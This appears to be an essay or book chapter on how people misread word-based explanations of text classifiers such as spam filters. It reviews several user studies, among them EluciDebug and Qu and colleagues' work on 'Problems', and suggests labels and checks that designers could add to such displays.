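*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, a program that shows word frequency and word influence side by side. EluciDebug looks like an email program and uses naive Bayes to sort messages into hockey and baseball folders. Its "Important words" panel has two bars for each word, one per topic. A bar's height is the word's probability in that topic, which depends on how often the word occurs in the topic's training messages. In one screenshot, "canadian" is about twice as likely in hockey messages as in baseball messages, and "player" is about equally likely in both.

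Users can drag a bar upwards to make a word more "important" to a topic. The program then adds imaginary occurrences of the word to that topic, much like the prior in *Fightin' Words*. Suppose the spam filter had such a panel and 100,000 words of mail in each class, with "invoice" occurring 200 times in spam and 50 times in normal mail. Doubling the word's spam bar would add 200 imaginary occurrences and raise its ratio from 4 to about 8. Doubling both bars would leave the ratio at about 4, so the word would look more important but have the same influence as before.

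The height of one bar is therefore a frequency, and readers can see evidence only by comparing the two bars. Even then, naive Bayes uses the ratio of the heights, while readers are more likely to notice the difference between them. The table shows the bars that the original spam filter's class rates would produce on a chart 100 millimetres tall.

| Word | Spam bar | Normal bar | Gap | Factor by which the word changes the odds |
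|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 95 mm | 95 mm | 0 mm | 1 |
| meeting | 6 mm | 30 mm | 24 mm | 5 (towards normal) |
| invoice | 20 mm | 5 mm | 15 mm | 4 (towards spam) |
| lottery | 2 mm | 0.1 mm | 1.9 mm | 20 (towards spam) |

A reader who ranks the words by bar height would put "the" first, while one who ranks them by the gap would choose "meeting". The bars for "lottery", the strongest word, would be hard to see.

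EluciDebug's other main display is a word cloud that explains the classification of a single message. Font size depends on the ratio of the word's two probabilities, raised to the power of the number of times the word occurs in the message, so a word with a ratio of 4 that occurs twice would count as 16. Colour shows which topic the word supports. This is an influence display, though it looks like an ordinary word cloud. When the user points at a word, a pop-up explains what determined its size.

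### What EluciDebug's users learned

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used the full program, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only correct message labels. Everyone had 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible, starting from ten training messages.

Participants then took a written test of their mental models. They received three short messages about swimming and tennis and were told that the software had learned from only these. For each of 12 new messages, they had to say which topic the classifier would choose and why. The researchers gave up to two points for the reason and none for the topic, because people could guess it.

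| What determined the classification | Maximum score | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious words | 8 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Subtle words | 8 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| Class sizes | 8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Total | 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

Most of the difference between the groups with and without explanations came from subtle words, which people don't normally associate with a topic but which affect the classifier because they occur in its training messages. People without explanations assumed the classifier used the words they would have used themselves, while people with explanations mostly recognised that it also used others.

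However, only the group with explanations had an "Important words" sheet for swimming and tennis during the test, so their higher scores partly show that they could look up a word on a chart. The full program also contained several displays and extra ways to correct the classifier, so the gain can't be credited to the bars or the word cloud alone. The scores also don't show whether anyone mistook two tall, equal bars for strong evidence.

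Participants scored low on questions about class sizes, which determine the classifier's prior odds. Word displays usually leave these odds out. If the spam filter had seen twice as many spam messages as normal ones, it would start at odds of 2 to 1 and label a message containing only "the" as spam. EluciDebug included a chart of folder sizes directly below the word cloud to explain this, but most participants in both groups still gave no correct answers about class sizes.

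### Taking frequency for influence

Designers can encourage this error by calling a class rate "importance". *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) describes an earlier email program that displayed a bar for each word between "Required" and "Forbidden". The bar's position showed the share of a folder's messages that contained the word, but the program presented it as the word's importance to the folder. Users could also request a view that compared the bars for two folders.

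In the paper's example, a user finds that the program has put a message about computer systems in the "Resumes" folder. The word "please" has equally high bars for "Resumes" and "Systems". She lowers the "Systems" bar because she rarely sees the word in those messages, but equal bars mean that "please" had no effect on the choice between the two folders.

Suppose "please" occurred in 40% of the messages in each folder and she lowered the figure for "Systems" to 20%. If the misfiled message contains "please", her change halves the odds of "Systems" and makes the mistake worse. If it doesn't, the odds rise by a third (0.8 ÷ 0.6), because this classifier also counts absent words as evidence. Her change may well be right about how often people write "please", but she can't tell from the height of the bar whether it will fix this mistake.

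Twenty-two students worked with the program in pairs, and 16 of them reported that when they tried to fix misfiled mail, they had difficulty working out which words mattered. This is weak evidence that they misunderstood the bars, because Kulesza and colleagues attributed most of the difficulty to the number of words, about 6,000, and found that participants had little trouble using the bars.

The students' conversations suggest that people can reason well about evidence when they choose the words. One pair rejected "working" as a sign of a résumé because it "could be used for anything really", and dropped "scheduling" because it could also appear in company news. In effect, they were comparing how often a word appears in each class, which a bar for a single folder doesn't allow. The most common type of question, 42% of the total, was about how to fix the classifier. These questions included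 which words to adjust and what would happen as a result, both of which depend on the words' influence.

The same confusion can be built into the display itself. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues highlighted three words in each email as the "most influential" for a naive Bayes classifier. They chose the words whose probabilities in the two classes had the largest difference, but naive Bayes uses the ratio of those probabilities. In the 100,000-word example, "of" and "invoice" tie on difference, although "invoice" is much stronger evidence of spam. The paper doesn't list removing stop words among its preparation steps, so some highlighted words may have been common ones with little influence.

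Smith-Renner and colleagues' first experiment used a classifier with 76.5% accuracy. People who saw the highlights trusted the classifier less and found it more frustrating. The researchers had expected frustration because explanations expose a classifier's flaws. But if some highlighted words had little influence, participants may have blamed the classifier for a fault in the display.

A comment in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues) comes closest to confusing a word's frequency with its influence. Thirteen people reviewed printed emails that a program had sorted into folders, along with explanations of its choices. One of them said that "bankruptcy" appeared "over and over again" in a message and called it the obvious word to use. But the program recorded only whether a word was present, so the repetitions made no difference. This was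 only one participant, who was suggesting a word rather than describing what the classifier did. Still, someone with the same intuition could easily assume that the largest words in a word cloud had the most influence.

A frequency display could carry a label such as "How often each word occurs in spam. This does not show which words the filter used." It could also print each word's rate in normal mail, so that readers can see that "the" is equally common in both. To check a word's influence, a reader needs to remove or replace it in several messages and run the classifier again. Pangram's users unintentionally ran this kind of test when they deleted the highlighted phrases.

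### Taking influence for a sensible reason

A word can influence a classifier for reasons that have little to do with its meaning. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) reports that Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) found the word "Chicago" to be a strong sign that a review of a Chicago hotel was fake. Perhaps people who invent a stay mention the city because they have no details about the room, but we can't confirm that from the influence score. The score is also no reason to distrust a real guest who writes "Chicago", or to expect the same word to expose fake reviews of hotels in Boston.

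People can make two opposite mistakes when they read a word display. Some reject a word that influenced the classifier because it makes no sense to them. One participant in the study by Stumpf and colleagues called "day", "soon" and "listed" "incredibly arbitrary keywords". Others accept a word and invent a reason for it. Qu and colleagues point out that Schuff and colleagues' participants came up with explanations for words coloured at random.

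Words that count against the label cause particular trouble. In their keyword-based explanations, Stumpf and colleagues listed up to five words that supported the chosen folder, then up to five that had made the classifier less sure. The second list showed influence accurately, and for the four-word message it would have included "meeting". No participant praised it, and some couldn't work out what it meant. They apparently expected every listed word to be a reason for the decision. EluciDebug's word cloud later gave each word the colour of the topic it supported, which seems clearer, but Kulesza and colleagues didn't test the colours separately.

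Qu and colleagues studied words whose influence on a classifier contradicts their usual meaning. They trained logistic regression classifiers on Amazon reviews of five types of product, with 200,000 reviews for each type. "Problems" was evidence of a positive review, because satisfied customers write phrases such as "no more problems". "Fit" was evidence of a negative review, because people tend to mention fit only when it is bad.

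Three hundred people each judged four such words, guessing which kind of review each word indicated and listing situations in which a reviewer might use it that way. One group had no help. The others saw a pie chart, example reviews, common phrases containing the word, or the pie chart with either examples or phrases.

The pie chart showed what share of the training reviews containing the word were positive and what share were negative. It therefore displays frequency in a way that compares the classes. For the spam filter, the spam slice would be 95% for "lottery", 80% for "invoice", 50% for "the" and 17% for "meeting". Because the filter's two classes are the same size, dividing the spam slice by the other slice gives the word's ratio, which for "invoice" is 80/20, or 4.

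Without help, people guessed the direction correctly half the time, no better than chance. The pie chart significantly improved their guesses, but it didn't teach them why the word had that effect. They were no better at thinking of valid situations, and they didn't rate the system as easier to understand or more trustworthy. Combining the pie chart with common phrases improved their guesses, the situations they listed and their ratings of the system.

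This is encouraging for frequency displays that compare classes, but the experiment could not detect whether participants mistook frequency for influence. Qu and colleagues used only words whose removal significantly reduced the classifier's accuracy. Participants also had to say whether the classifier should treat each word as strong evidence, and the right answer was always yes, so someone who trusted every lopsided pie chart would have scored well. A harder test would include words like "attached" in the earlier lasso example, which can be much more common in one class and still have no influence.

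An influence display could include the note "These words changed the filter's score. They may not be good reasons." To check whether a word is a good reason, a reader should see typical phrases containing it from both classes, as in Qu and colleagues' best condition. Testing the classifier on texts from another source would show whether the pattern holds outside the training data. Both checks take time, so it helps to know which words need them. Qu and colleagues used a language model, BART, to rate how positive each word sounded, and the ratings correlated strongly (0.91) with people's judgments of 600 words. A program could use such a model to flag influential words that are likely to puzzle readers.

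### Taking one decision for a general rule

Whether removing a word changes a message's label depends on the other words in the message. Removing "lottery" from the four-word message changes its label from spam to normal, so a reader might conclude that the filter generally needs "lottery" to call such a message spam. But "lottery" has the same weight in a message containing only "lottery" and "invoice", and removing it there lowers the odds of spam from 80 to 4, which still leaves the message labeled as spam.

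Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, tested whether people could apply what they learned from explanations of a classifier's decisions to new texts. The classifiers, one linear and one based on BERT, separated real hotel reviews from fake ones with almost 90% accuracy. People are only about 60% accurate at this task, so participants had few reliable ideas of their own about which words should matter.

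The 173 participants guessed the classifier's label for each review. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence in its label, without changing the experience the review described. They could replace "my husband and I" with "we", for example, but couldn't invent rude staff. The classifier's confidence updated as they typed. After every two practice reviews with highlighted words, they worked on one test review without highlights.

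For the linear classifier, the highlights showed its weights. For BERT, one group saw LIME scores and another saw integrated gradients. Two more groups saw the weights of a linear classifier that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT's labels on about 13,700 other reviews. It matched BERT's labels 88.2% of the time. One of these two groups also saw that classifier's 20 strongest words for each class during practice.

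| Classifier | Display during practice | Correct guesses | Fall in confidence on test reviews (points) | Test reviews whose label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1% | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Linear | Its own weights | 54.5% | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| BERT | Imitator's weights | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
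| BERT | Imitator's weights and word lists | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

No display clearly improved people's guesses, even for the linear classifier. Knowing a few influential words isn't enough to predict a label, because the reader also has to judge how all the other words add up. A person editing the text can lower the classifier's confidence by changing one or two words, without knowing the total.

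The linear classifier's weights appeared to help people edit the test reviews, but the gain is uncertain. Arora and colleagues describe it as statistically significant, but the range in their table, −0.2 to 6.0 points, includes zero. The same doubt applies to the imitator's weights alone. Showing the imitator's weights together with the word lists had a clear effect, with confidence falling 14.3 points more than it did with no explanation (range 8.7 to 19.9).

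Integrated gradients helped participants during practice, while they could see the highlights, but neither it nor LIME helped with the test reviews. Participants could use the scores for the review in front of them but couldn't turn 20 such explanations into rules for the next review. They struggled even though they paid attention to the highlights. In the LIME group, 67% of the first words participants replaced were among the 20% most strongly highlighted, but these edits contributed less to lowering BERT's confidence than edits to words highlighted by the other methods.

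Besides being general, the word lists suggested words to add, whereas highlights can mark only words already in a review. About 18% of the insertions in the test reviews contained a listed word. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning general rules and how much from having useful words to insert. Still, it shows that a simple summary of BERT's behaviour over thousands of reviews could be more useful than detailed scores for single reviews.

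A rule that a reader learns from one classifier may be wrong for another. Qu and colleagues' reviews of car products and pet products had separate classifiers. "Minutes" was evidence of a positive review for car products, where people wrote that something took five minutes to install, but of a negative review for pet products, where people wrote that something broke within minutes.

People also make the opposite mistake, drawing conclusions about one decision from a general chart. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for classifiers that predicted the risk of disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index. One was a bar chart of each measurement's overall importance. Participants judged one statement that they could check against the chart and one that they could not, such as the claim that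 raising someone's body mass index and insulin would increase their predicted risk. The chart did not show whether a measurement raised or lowered the predicted risk, so the correct answer was "cannot infer".

On the first kind of statement, 68% answered correctly. Fewer than 39% recognised that they couldn't judge the second kind from the chart, and those who got this wrong were more confident than those who got it right. Some may have answered wrongly because people taking a quiz are reluctant to say that they can't tell. Over the whole study, participants chose "cannot infer" for about two of their eight statements, although it was the right answer to four. The data were also medical measurements rather than words.

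Even so, a reader could easily make the same mistake with the spam filter's chart of total influence by reading the long bar for "meeting" as a sign of spam. Xuan and colleagues also cite a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people drew general conclusions from explanations of single decisions and overestimated how well they understood the classifier.

A heat map of one message could carry the caption "These colours apply to this message only." A useful check is to show the same word in several other messages, including some where it has little effect, and let the reader guess the classifier's output before revealing it. A chart for a whole collection should show whether each word counts for or against the class, as the scatter plot of frequency and influence does.

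Labels may not be enough to prevent misreadings. Xuan and colleagues told participants that the bars showed how important each measurement was "overall", but many still inferred a direction of effect from them. They recommend stating what an explanation leaves out and adding another explanation that supplies it. None of these studies compared the same word display with and without such a warning, so a designer who adds one should test it by asking people to predict the classifier's output on new messages.
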